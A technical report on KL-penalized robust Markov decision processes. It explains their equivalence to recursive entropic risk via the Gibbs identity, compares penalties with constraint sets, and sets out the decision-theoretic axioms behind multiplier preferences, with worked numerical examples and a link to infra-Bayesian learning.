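# KL-Penalized Robust Markov Decision Processes as Learnable Non-Crisp Hypotheses

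## What is a penalized robust Markov decision process, and what would it mean to learn one?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of a decision maker who acts repeatedly in a world where the result of each action is partly random. It is the basic model of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards it receives. A robust MDP adds an imagined adversary who changes the probabilities of those results, and the decision maker plans for the worst the adversary can do. In a penalized robust MDP, the adversary may change the probabilities by any amount, but it incurs a penalty that grows as they move away from a reference model.

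### States, actions and values

In the textbook form given in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025), a Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1 for taking action a in state s. It also has transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance that the next state is s′ and depend only on the current state and action.

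An Alignment Forum post on *crisp supra decision processes* gives a small example. A population of Sumatran tigers is either extant or extinct, and every year a conservation group either protects it from poaching or spends the money elsewhere. A protected population has a 0.06 probability of dying out within the year, and extinction is permanent.

A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

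V^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], starting from s₀ = s.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one, and no policy can have a value above 1/(1−γ) = 10. 1/(1−γ) is called the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of steps that matter. Other work drops the discount and divides time into episodes of H steps, restarting the process after each one.

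Some policy is best from every state at once, and its value V* satisfies the Bellman equation

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′. The best value today is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average of the best value tomorrow. Anyone who knows P can solve this by starting from an arbitrary guess and applying the right-hand side over and over, because each pass shrinks the largest error by at least a factor γ.

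### An adversary with a fence, and an adversary with a bill

P may be wrong. A policy that does well in a simulator can fail badly when the real transition probabilities differ slightly from the simulated ones. In a robust MDP, P remains the nominal model, the reference from which deviations are measured, but an adversary can substitute other transition probabilities Q.

In a constrained robust MDP, the adversary may choose any Q in a fixed set without penalty. The policy's score is its value under the worst Q in the set. The set is usually a ball containing every Q whose divergence from P is at most some radius ρ. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It also makes the set rectangular, which means that the adversary's choice at one state-action pair doesn't affect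 its options at any other. Because the set is rectangular, the Bellman equation still holds, with the average over P replaced by the lowest average the adversary can reach.

The KL divergence of Q from P is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between them:

KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(s′) log( Q(s′)/P(s′) ).

Suppose the conservationists do nothing and the nominal model gives extinction a probability of 0.08. An adversary who raises this to 0.2 has moved by

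0.2 × log(0.2/0.08) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.92) ≈ 0.183 − 0.112 = 0.071

in natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: with the roles of 0.08 and 0.2 exchanged it comes to about 0.055. It is also infinite whenever Q gives some chance to an event that P rules out. Extinct tigers never return under the nominal model, so no finite budget buys an adversary their return.

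The penalized robust MDP does away with the fence. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, write the problem for a general penalty. With the KL divergence as the penalty it reads

sup over π, inf over Q₀, Q₁, … of E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + (γ/β) KL( Qₜ(·|sₜ,aₜ) || P(·|sₜ,aₜ) ) ) ].

The supremum (sup) means that the agent picks the policy π with the highest resulting score. The infimum (inf) means that, for each policy, the adversary picks the transition probabilities that make the score lowest. It can choose any transition probabilities Qₜ, and these can differ at every time step. The expectation E is over the histories that arise when π supplies the actions and Qₜ, in place of P, supplies the next states. The KL term is added because it penalizes the adversary, which is trying to minimize the total. The agent doesn't actually receive this term as reward. The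 penalty has an extra factor of γ because changing the transition probabilities at time t takes effect at time t+1, so the penalty is discounted by the same amount as the effect.

The positive number β determines how heavily the adversary is penalized for deviating from the nominal model. When β is small, the penalty is heavy and the problem is close to ordinary planning in the nominal model. As β grows, the adversary deviates further and the agent has to be more careful. So β also measures risk aversion, and Zhang and colleagues prove that planning against this adversary is the same as maximizing a recursive entropic risk measure.

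One step of the tiger problem illustrates the adversary's calculation. Let next year's value be 1 if the tigers survive and 0 if they do not, omitting the common factor γ.

| Extinction probability the adversary picks | Average value | KL from 0.08 | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.920 | 0 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.012 | 0.887 | 0.899 |
| 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.071 | 0.871 | 0.943 |
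| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 1.111 | 1.723 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 2.526 | 2.526 | 5.051 |

The adversary minimizes the total. At β = 1 it moves to about 0.19, close to the third row. At β = ½ that move would add more penalty than it takes off the agent's score, so the adversary stops near 0.125. It always moves at least slightly away from the nominal model, because the first small step adds almost no penalty. A constrained adversary with a ball of radius 0.071 can move to 0.2 without penalty, which gives the agent a score of 0.800, but it cannot move to 0.21.

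The constrained problem is formally a special case of the general penalized one. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a penalty of zero inside a set and infinity outside it is equivalent to the constraint. They recommend a soft penalty when no explicit uncertainty set is available. This situation seems to me common, because a modeller may find large deviations less plausible than small ones without knowing where to set a boundary.

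Such a modeller considers small deviations more likely than large ones, and a penalty that grows with the deviation expresses this without a cutoff. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical reason to use a penalty, since optimization is easier without the constraint. It also lists the names used for these models, including penalized, soft and regularized robust MDPs. The β in that paper multiplies the divergence, so it is the reciprocal of the β above.

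### Two measures of learning

So far the planner knows P. A learner does not, and has to estimate it from observed transitions.

Sample complexity is the number of observations a learner needs to find a good policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) defines it for the entropic objective, and the definition has the same form for ordinary MDPs. A policy is ε-optimal if its value falls short of V* by at most ε in every state. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-correct on a class of MDPs if, for every MDP in the class, it outputs an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1−δ. The definition allows an error of ε because a finite sample never determines a probability exactly, and a failure probability of δ because any sample may be unrepresentative. The guarantee must hold for every MDP in the class because the true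 MDP is unknown.

For ordinary MDPs with S states and A actions, and a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action, the learner needs on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors. Chi and colleagues present both an algorithm that achieves this and a proof that no algorithm can do better. For the tigers, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 400,000 samples before constants and logarithms. Halving ε quadruples this number.

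Regret measures what learning costs along the way. The learner plays K episodes, with policy πₖ in episode k, and the regret adds up the shortfalls:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V*(s₁ᵏ) − V^πₖ(s₁ᵏ) ],

where s₁ᵏ is the state in which episode k starts. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to K. One that does learn has regret growing more slowly than K, so that its average shortfall per episode goes to zero. In ordinary episodic MDPs the best growth that any algorithm can guarantee is about √(SAH³K), which means that four times as many episodes bring only twice the regret.

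Both measures carry over to robust problems once the penalized or worst-case value replaces the ordinary one, but the data usually still come from the nominal model. Wang and colleagues assume that the learner has only samples from the nominal transition probabilities. He and colleagues sort the literature by whether the learner gets its data from a simulator, a fixed dataset or live interaction, and the nominal model is the usual source in each case. Even a learner that acts for itself runs its policies in the nominal environment, both in their work and in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025). Its regret is then a sum of shortfalls in robust value, which is defined by an adversary that is absent from training. This report calls it nominal-data regret. It suits an engineer who trains a robot in simulation and wants some protection against differences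 between the simulator and the real world.

### Hypotheses about a world too complex to model

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical framework for studying learning agents that, according to the overview *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, grew out of a research agenda by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy. It addresses a different problem, the failure of realizability, which is the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. An algorithm that is correct on a class of MDPs has no guarantee when the true environment lies outside the class. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that this is always the case for an agent in the physical world, because an exact Markov description of that world would need an astronomical number of states. Realizability can also fail because of other agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026),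 in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, consider two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against the whole class may itself lie outside it, in which case at least one player's assumption is false.

The remedy is to let a hypothesis be a partial description, which fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* states the aim as behaving well while assuming only that the environment has some easily computed properties the agent can exploit. A partial hypothesis is usually represented by a credal set, a nonempty set of probability distributions that is closed (contains its limit points) and convex (contains every mixture of its members).

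For example, if nobody manages the tigers, their chance of extinction depends on how well the core subpopulations connect. It is 0.08 if connectivity is 50% and 0.2 if connectivity is 25%. Connectivity is hard to measure and changes with the supply of prey, and a full model would have to track both. The two-state model instead allows any extinction probability from 0.08 to 0.2. It is true as long as the real probability stays in that range, even if that probability changes from year to year for reasons the model omits.

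An agent cannot average over a credal set, because the set assigns no weights to its members. It instead uses the maximin rule, which picks the option with the highest worst-case expected reward across the distributions in the set. Doing nothing about the tigers is therefore treated as a 0.2 risk of extinction. The maximin value is a lower bound on the agent's expected reward in any environment consistent with the hypothesis, including the real one, which nobody could write down. Partial descriptions overlap, so several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret on all the true ones will earn, on average, at least roughly the highest of their maximin values.

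A credal set admits some distributions and excludes the others, like the uncertainty set of a constrained robust MDP. Infra-Bayesian theory also allows non-crisp hypotheses, which attach a number to each distribution they admit, and a KL penalty looks like a natural source of them. Non-crisp hypotheses have had less attention, since the regret bounds of Appel and Kosoy and of Kosoy and Pathak are for credal sets. If penalized robust MDPs do qualify as non-crisp hypotheses, there are already a number of theorems about learning them.

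Robust MDPs are hard to learn because of how the data are generated. According to Appel and Kosoy, most work on learning them assumes that the adversary's options form a ball and that the training data come from the ball's centre. They drop both assumptions. In their setting, the adversary each round picks a distribution that the true hypothesis allows, possibly based on the whole history, and the learner sees an outcome from that distribution. The learner's regret is how far it falls short of the hypothesis's worst-case value under these conditions.

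In the tiger example, a conservationist with nominal data observes many populations, finds that about 8 in 100 die out, and can calculate the adversary's penalty for any deviation from that rate. If the adversary generates the data, the frequency may be 19 in 100 for a decade and then change, and the nominal probability of 0.08, which all the penalties depend on, may never show up in the records. Existing theorems about penalized problems mostly assume nominal data. The open question is how much of what they establish holds when the adversary generates the data.

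## Why does a KL penalty turn worst-case planning into entropic risk?

Planning in a penalized robust MDP requires solving the adversary's problem at every state and action, where the adversary can choose any distribution over next states. When the penalty is a KL divergence, the adversary's minimum has a simple formula, called the entropic value, that involves only the nominal model. A risk-averse planner who ignores adversaries but evaluates outcomes by the entropic value therefore chooses the same actions. Many of the theorems about learning KL-penalized problems come from research on this kind of risk aversion.

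### The Gibbs identity

Take a single random payoff V with finitely many outcomes x, nominal probabilities P(x), and some β greater than 0. The identity is

min over Q of { E_Q[V] + KL(Q||P)/β } = −(1/β) log E_P[exp(−βV)].

The left side is the adversary's problem at one step, and the right side is the entropic value of V under the nominal model. This identity is the Gibbs or Donsker–Varadhan variational formula, and *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) uses it to connect risk with robustness.

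The proof is short. Write Z for E_P[exp(−βV)] and define a new distribution

Q*(x) = P(x) exp(−βV(x)) / Z,

where dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Then take any Q with a finite penalty and compute its divergence from Q*. Since log Q*(x) = log P(x) − βV(x) − log Z,

KL(Q||Q*) = KL(Q||P) + β E_Q[V] + log Z.

Dividing by β and rearranging gives

E_Q[V] + KL(Q||P)/β = −(1/β) log Z + KL(Q||Q*)/β.

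Only the last term on the right depends on Q. It is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, so Q* is the adversary's single best choice and the minimum is −(1/β) log Z. The last term is exactly how much the adversary loses by choosing another Q.

Exponential tilting turns P into Q* by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(−βV) and rescaling. If one outcome is worth one unit more than another, tilting cuts its odds relative to the other by a factor of e^β. For the tigers at β = 1, the odds of survival fall from 0.92 : 0.08 to about 0.34 : 0.08. This gives extinction a probability of about 0.19, the same value the adversary chose earlier.

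Other divergences have less convenient dual formulas. In *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*, Tang, Liu and Xu (2025) give a formula for a large family of divergences, but the planner still has to maximize over one auxiliary number, which they warn can be numerically difficult. With the KL divergence, setting a derivative to zero gives the best value of that number directly, and substituting it into the formula gives the Gibbs identity.

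### A safe arm and a risky arm

Suppose an agent must choose between two arms of a slot machine. The safe arm always pays 0.5. The risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise.

The safe arm's entropic value is 0.5 for every β, because its nominal model allows only one outcome and the adversary can't introduce another. For the risky arm at β = 1,

E_P[exp(−V)] = 0.9 × 0.368 + 0.1 ≈ 0.431, and −log 0.431 ≈ 0.841.

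The adversary's side of the identity gives the same number. Tilting lowers the probability of a win from 0.9 to 0.331/0.431 ≈ 0.768. The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the original is about 0.073, and 0.768 + 0.073 = 0.841. The agent still prefers the risky arm. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

| β | Adversary's probability of a win | Penalty, KL/β | Entropic value of the risky arm |
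|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.881 | 0.010 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.073 | 0.841 |
| 4.39 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.230 | 0.230 |

The agent switches to the safe arm at β = 2 log 9, or about 4.39. At that value, the adversary has swapped the nominal probabilities of winning and losing, so the risky arm wins one time in ten.

As β goes to 0, the entropic value approaches the ordinary expectation, here 0.9. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives the first correction, which is that for small β the entropic value is approximately E[V] − (β/2) Var(V). The risky arm has variance 0.09, so the approximation gives 0.891 at β = 0.2, which is accurate to three decimals. At β = 1 it gives 0.855, which is too high because the entropic value depends on every moment of the payoff and the approximation keeps only the first two.

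As β goes to infinity, the entropic value approaches v, the lowest payoff with positive probability under the nominal distribution P. Let p be the probability of v. Then E_P[exp(−βV)] lies between p·exp(−βv) and exp(−βv), so the entropic value lies between v and v + log(1/p)/β. For the risky arm, the upper bound is 2.30/β, which falls to zero as β grows. The limit is the same even if p is one in a billion, although β must then be large before the worst outcome dominates. Outcomes with zero nominal probability have no effect at any β.

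The entropic value of an arm is its expected reward under the tilted distribution plus the KL penalty. Treating the tilted distribution as the agent's pessimistic belief omits the penalty and can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose the safe arm gives a reward of 0.8. At β = 1, the entropic planner values the risky arm at 0.841 and takes it. A planner who believed that the risky arm wins with probability 0.768 would value it at 0.768 and take the safe arm. The difference of 0.073 is the penalty, which measures how implausible the adversary's choice is.

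*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes conditions under which the belief reading does hold. In its model, the adversary distorts the distribution of outside shocks, so for any fixed distortion the penalty is the same for every decision rule and doesn't affect which rule is best. In an MDP, the penalty depends on the state and action, so it can differ between actions.

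### From one step to a whole decision process

In the penalized robust MDP, the payoff at stake in each step is the value of the next state. Applying the Gibbs identity there turns the Bellman equation from a game into a formula:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ min_Q { E_Q[V*(s′)] + KL(Q||P(·|s,a))/β } ]

= maxₐ [ r(s,a) − (γ/β) log E_P[exp(−βV*(s′))] ].

The second line is the recursive entropic Bellman equation whose sample complexity Bahrami and colleagues analyze. In the original problem, though, the agent commits to an entire policy before the adversary picks an entire sequence of transition probabilities. Reducing this to a game played one step at a time requires a proof.

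Zhang and colleagues prove it for a much larger class of penalties, using the theory of convex risk measures. A convex risk measure σ assigns each payoff V a number that is higher when the payoff is riskier. If one payoff is at least as good as another in every outcome, its risk is no higher. Adding a sure amount m to a payoff lowers its risk by exactly m. σ is also convex, which captures the benefit of diversification: a blend of two payoffs never has more risk than the same blend of their separate risks.

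A theorem of Föllmer and Schied (2002) shows that every such measure comes from an adversary with a penalty. For each σ there is a penalty D(Q) such that

−σ(V) = min over Q of { E_Q[V] + D(Q) }, with D(Q) = sup over V of { −σ(V) − E_Q[V] }.

The second formula recovers the penalty from the risk measure. For the entropic risk measure, σ(V) = (1/β) log E_P[exp(−βV)], the penalty is KL(Q||P)/β and the dual form is the Gibbs identity. For the average over the worst half of outcomes, the penalty is zero for any Q that at most doubles each nominal probability and infinite for every other Q, so the penalized problem becomes a constrained one. The risky arm is then worth 0.8, because the adversary can raise the chance of a loss from 0.1 to 0.2.

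This tail average is also *coherent*, so doubling all payoffs doubles the risk. The entropic risk measure isn't coherent, because doubling the payoffs is equivalent to doubling β and then doubling the resulting value. An agent with a fixed β therefore becomes more cautious as the stakes rise.

The equivalence theorem of Zhang and colleagues concerns an MDP with a convex risk measure σ for each state and action, based on the nominal probabilities P(·|s,a), and the penalty D that the dual formula pairs with σ. A risk-sensitive MDP replaces the average over next states in the Bellman equation with −σ. In a penalized robust MDP, an adversary chooses the transition probabilities and incurs the penalty D. The theorem shows that every stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at all times) has the same value in both problems, that the optimal values are equal, and that some deterministic stationary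 policy is optimal. Although the adversary may vary its choices over time, it does equally well by using the same transition probabilities at every visit to a state-action pair. With the KL penalty, these probabilities are proportional to P(s′|s,a) exp(−βV*(s′)).

The proof is by induction on the horizon. Suppose the claim holds for h steps, and add one step at the front. Letting the agent see the adversary's first move before planning the rest can only help the agent, so it gives an upper bound on the longer problem's value. Making the agent follow the policy that is optimal for the remaining h steps gives a lower bound. The two bounds are equal because that policy is optimal from every state the first move could lead to. The infinite-horizon result follows because each application of the Bellman equation shrinks errors by a factor of γ. This shrinkage requires only the first two properties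 of a risk measure, which imply that if two value functions differ by at most c everywhere, their risks also differ by at most c.

For anyone applying the theorem, it matters that the penalty depends on the state, the action and the nominal model, but not on the agent's policy. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier results for Markov risk measures, another way of applying risk measures to MDPs. In the robust version of those problems, the adversary's options usually change with the policy being evaluated.

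The theorem's other feature is that it averages over the agent's random choice of action in the ordinary way and applies the risk measure only to what happens next. If the agent tosses a fair coin between the safe and risky arms at β = 1, the theorem's value is the average of 0.5 and 0.841, about 0.671. A Markov risk measure applies the entropic formula to the whole lottery, including the coin, and gives 0.656. In the first calculation the adversary moves after seeing which arm came up, and in the second it can also bias the coin. The two calculations agree for deterministic policies. They also have the same optimum under entropic risk, because E[exp(−βV)] for a mixture of actions is an average of its values for the individual actions and can't be lower than the smallest of those values. For some other risk measures, such as the mean semi-deviation, a randomized policy can be strictly better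 and the optimal values can differ.

### Penalties along a trajectory

So far we have penalized the adversary separately at every step. We could also treat a whole trajectory as a single outcome and penalize the adversary once for changing the distribution over trajectories. Without discounting, the total penalty is the same.

Fix a deterministic policy. The probability of a trajectory under the nominal model is the product of its transition probabilities, and likewise under the adversary's model. The logarithm of the ratio of two products is the sum of the logarithms of the ratios. Averaging this sum under the adversary's model gives the chain rule:

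KL(Q||P) for trajectories = E_Q[ Σₜ KL(Qₜ(·|sₜ,aₜ) || P(·|sₜ,aₜ)) ].

The penalty therefore weights each deviation by how often the adversary's own model reaches the state where it happens. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, use a similar decomposition to split uncertainty about a future observation and an unknown parameter into parts.

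Applying the Gibbs identity to the total undiscounted reward R, with trajectories as the outcomes, gives the policy a penalized value of −(1/β) log E_P[exp(−βR)]. This is the entropic value of the whole return. By the chain rule, the penalty on trajectories is the sum of the one-step penalties, so backward recursion must give the same value.

As a check, suppose the agent plays the risky arm once and, only if it wins, plays it again. The return is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81, so its entropic value at β = 1 is 1.416. The recursive calculation gives the same value. The second play is worth 0.841, so a first win is worth 1.841, and receiving 1.841 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise has an entropic value of 1.416. The adversary lowers the win probability from 0.9 to 0.588 on the first play but only to 0.768 on the second, because a first loss also rules out the second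 play. The divergence is 0.333 at the first step and 0.073 at the second. Under the adversary's model, the agent reaches the second step with probability 0.588, so the total is 0.333 + 0.588 × 0.073 = 0.376, which is also the divergence between the two distributions over complete trajectories.

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proves this equivalence for finite-horizon MDPs with costs in place of rewards. The proof relies on a tower property of the entropic value: computing it first conditionally on the next state, and then over next states, gives the same result as computing it all at once. (The published formulas multiply the divergence by the risk parameter where they should divide by it.)

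With discounting, recursive and whole-return entropic risk no longer agree. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate this with an example from Jaquette (1976), in which an agent picks between two gambles every second period. After discounting within the cycle, gamble f pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, while g pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The discount factor is ½ per period, and β = 1. Under recursive entropic risk, the agent faces the same problem in every cycle and always picks g, for a value of about 1.40. Under whole-return entropic risk, discounting shrinks the stakes by a factor of four each cycle, which makes the agent less cautious, so it plans to pick g once and f from then on. This plan is inconsistent over time, because an agent that reconsidered after the first cycle would face its original problem and pick g again.

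Howard and Matheson (1972) first studied MDPs with an exponential criterion for the total reward, and the term "risk-sensitive" comes from their paper. Jacobson (1973) and Whittle (1981) linked risk sensitivity to robustness by showing that, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, solving a penalized game against an adversary yields the risk-sensitive control law. As Hansen and colleagues recount, this work had no discounting. Economists needed it, and in 1995 Hansen and Sargent added it by applying the risk adjustment recursively to future value. In 2012, Osogami extended the undiscounted equivalence to general finite MDPs. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers the discounted recursive case with any convex penalty.

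A KL ball on trajectories is much harder to handle than a KL penalty. Under a penalty, each unit of divergence is penalized equally wherever it occurs, so the adversary can choose what to do in one state without regard to its choices elsewhere. A ball of radius ρ limits the total divergence over the whole trajectory. Any divergence the adversary uses early is unavailable later, so the set is not rectangular and the Bellman equation no longer holds with the state alone. Hansen and colleagues restore it in their continuous-time model by adding the remaining divergence allowance, which they call continuation entropy, as an extra state variable. The penalized version of the same problem does not need this variable.

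Replacing the ball with a rectangular set that contains it can make the adversary far too powerful. In an example constructed for this report, a fair coin is tossed eleven times, and the adversary fixes the last toss as heads, but only after one particular sequence of the first ten. The divergence at that toss is log 2 ≈ 0.693, but the sequence occurs with probability 1/1024, so the divergence between trajectory distributions is only about 0.0007. A ball of radius 0.001 allows this change after any one of the 1,024 sequences, but not after all of them at once. A rectangular set containing the ball must allow it after all of them at once, which is a divergence of 0.693. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, warn of a related problem, that enlarging a set of models to make it rectangular can leave a degenerate decision problem when the decision maker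 is also concerned about misspecification.

### When does a penalty match a constraint?

Constrained robust MDPs avoid this difficulty by giving the adversary a separate ball at every state and action. At a single step, Lagrange duality relates such a ball to the penalty:

min { E_Q[V] : KL(Q||P) ≤ ρ } = sup over β > 0 of { −(1/β) log E_P[exp(−βV)] − ρ/β }.

Any Q in the ball has a penalty of at most ρ/β, so its expected payoff is at least the entropic value minus ρ/β for every β. The worst-case payoff equals this bound at the best β because the KL divergence is convex. The Lagrange multiplier is 1/β, the rate at which the agent's worst-case payoff falls as the radius grows. For the risky arm, β = 1 matches a ball of radius 0.073. The adversary picks a win probability of 0.768 in both problems, and subtracting 0.073 from the entropic value of 0.841 gives the constrained value of 0.768.

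The match holds only for that payoff. If all the payoffs are multiplied by five, the safe arm pays 2.5 and the risky arm pays 5 or nothing. The adversary in the ball still picks 0.768, so the risky arm is worth 3.84 and the constrained agent takes it. The penalized adversary at β = 1 now has five times as much to gain from each change in probability, so the risky arm's entropic value is 2.24 and the penalized agent takes the safe arm. β would have to be 0.2 to match the ball again.

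In an MDP, an adversary with a fixed penalty rate barely changes the transition probabilities where the possible next states have similar values, and changes them a lot where the values differ a lot. An adversary with a fixed radius generally uses all of it wherever the values differ at all. Reproducing the ball's effect with penalties therefore takes a different β at each state and action, and these β values depend on the value function, which the planner is trying to compute. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) finds a similar dependence for balls defined by a norm. It rewrites the robust problem as an ordinary one with an added regularization term, which depends on the value function when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

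Some papers describe a closer relationship between penalties and constraints than the one above. Tang and colleagues cite a result that penalized and constrained robust values are equivalent "as long as the regularizer is properly chosen", and in their own simulations well-chosen penalties give the same policies as constraints. This is consistent with the looser relationship, because the proper choice depends on the problem. For a single budget covering the whole future, Hansen and colleagues prove that each solution of the constrained problem is also a solution of the penalized problem at some penalty rate. Going from a penalty rate to a matching budget also requires assuming that the agent and the adversary can swap the order of their moves. They also point out that the best multiplier, or penalty rate, depends on the decision rule under evaluation. Hansen and Sargent's slides *Constraint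 and Multiplier Preferences* (2016) accordingly treat the two as different preference orderings. Constraint preferences fix the budget, and with it a single set of models for all plans, while multiplier preferences fix the penalty rate.

In practice the two approaches can still lead to similar behaviour. Zhang and colleagues test this on a ring of 14 states with different rewards, where an agent can stay or move one step either way but sometimes lands one state off target. When such errors are rare, a planner with β = 0.1 goes to the state with the largest reward, which has poor states close by. With β = 1 it chooses a smaller reward in a safer part of the ring. They then compare the policies' worst-case values in KL balls of various sizes. For large balls, the risk-sensitive policies do better than the ordinary optimal policy. They are about as robust as policies optimized for a particular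 ball, and sometimes more robust when the test ball is much larger than the one used in that optimization. Raising β tends to lower the worst-case value in small balls and raise it in large ones, so someone who wants protection against a ball of known size still has to tune β for each problem.

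## Which preferences does the penalized objective represent?

Choosing a penalty over a constraint, or one β over another, changes which gambles an agent accepts. Decision theorists start instead from the agent's choices, impose axioms on them, and prove which formula the agent must be maximizing if the axioms hold. Their results for the KL penalty show what an agent commits to by using it and how much of that commitment an observer could detect.

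In 1954 Leonard Savage gave axioms under which an agent acts as if it maximized expected utility under a single probability distribution. Hansen and Sargent point out that Savage's axioms removed from the theory the fear of a wrong model, which the economist Frank Knight had earlier taken seriously. Variational preferences bring that fear back by weakening the axioms.

### A penalty derived from choices

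The agent chooses between acts. An act specifies what the agent receives in each state of the world, where a state is now any way the uncertainty could turn out, such as the tigers surviving the year. An act can give the agent a lottery with known odds, so we can mix two acts by tossing a coin with known odds after the state is revealed to decide which act's outcome the agent receives.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity Aversion, Robustness, and the Variational Representation of Preferences*, characterize the agents that rank every act f by

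V(f) = min over Q of { E_Q[u(f)] + c(Q) }.

Here u is a utility function. The penalty c(Q) is convex, never negative and zero for at least one Q, and it meets a mild continuity condition. One step of the penalized robust MDP is the case where u is the value of the next state and c(Q) is KL(Q||P)/β.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) lists the axioms in full, and expected utility also meets most of them. The agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive and continuous. It prefers some acts to others, and it never ranks an act lower than one that is worse in every state. The remaining two are uncertainty aversion and weak certainty independence.

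Uncertainty aversion requires that if an agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and a winning bet on the colour of one ball is worth 1. An agent whose nominal model gives each colour probability 1/2, with β = 1, values a bet on either colour at 0.380. If a fair coin tossed after the draw decides which bet the agent holds, the agent wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth 0.5. A randomized policy in a penalized MDP doesn't gain from mixing in this way, because the adversary moves after the agent's coin has landed, and the gamble is still worth 0.380.

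Weak certainty independence is the axiom that allows a graded penalty. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) axiomatized the maximin rule using a stronger condition, certainty independence, which says that mixing two acts with the same sure outcome, at any weight, never changes which act is better. The weak version requires only that, when two acts are mixed with the same sure outcome at a fixed weight, replacing that outcome with another sure outcome never changes which mixture is better.

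The two slot-machine arms show the difference. At β = 1, the agent takes the safe arm when all payoffs are five times their original size. Mixing each arm with a sure zero, at weight 4/5 on the zero, shrinks the payoffs to their original size, and the agent switches back to the risky arm. This reversal violates certainty independence. Replacing the zero with a sure 10 adds 8 to both values, so the agent still prefers the risky arm, as the weak axiom requires.

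Certainty independence rules out graded penalties because it makes the ranking insensitive to scale. Multiplying all utilities by k multiplies the adversary's possible gains by k but leaves c unchanged, which is equivalent to dividing the penalty by k. The ranking can survive this for every k only if c/k equals c, so every penalty must be zero or infinite. The representation then has these special cases:

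| Penalty c(Q) | What the agent maximizes |
|---|---|
| Zero at P, infinite elsewhere | Expected utility under P |
| Zero on a closed convex set, infinite outside it | The lowest expected utility over the set (maxmin expected utility) |
| KL(Q‖P)/β | The entropic value of utility (Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences) |
| χ²(Q‖P)/(2β), where χ² = Σ(Q−P)²/P | Mean minus β/2 times the variance, for payoffs that are not too spread out |

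If two agents have the same utility function, the one whose penalty is lower at every Q is more averse to uncertainty. Raising β lowers the KL penalty everywhere, so it makes the agent more averse to uncertainty.

### What is special about KL?

Strzalecki singles out multiplier preferences by adding Savage's sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcomes whenever some event does not occur, the choice between them should not depend on what those shared outcomes are.

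Maxmin agents can violate this. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A maxmin agent who allows every proportion prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, because the worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. If both bets also pay on yellow, the agent switches to black, since "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 while "red or yellow" might win with probability only 1/3. The switch is a violation because the two bets in each comparison pay the same if yellow is drawn. Many people also choose this way, but an agent with multiplier preferences over the three colours can't, which counts against those preferences as a description of human behaviour.

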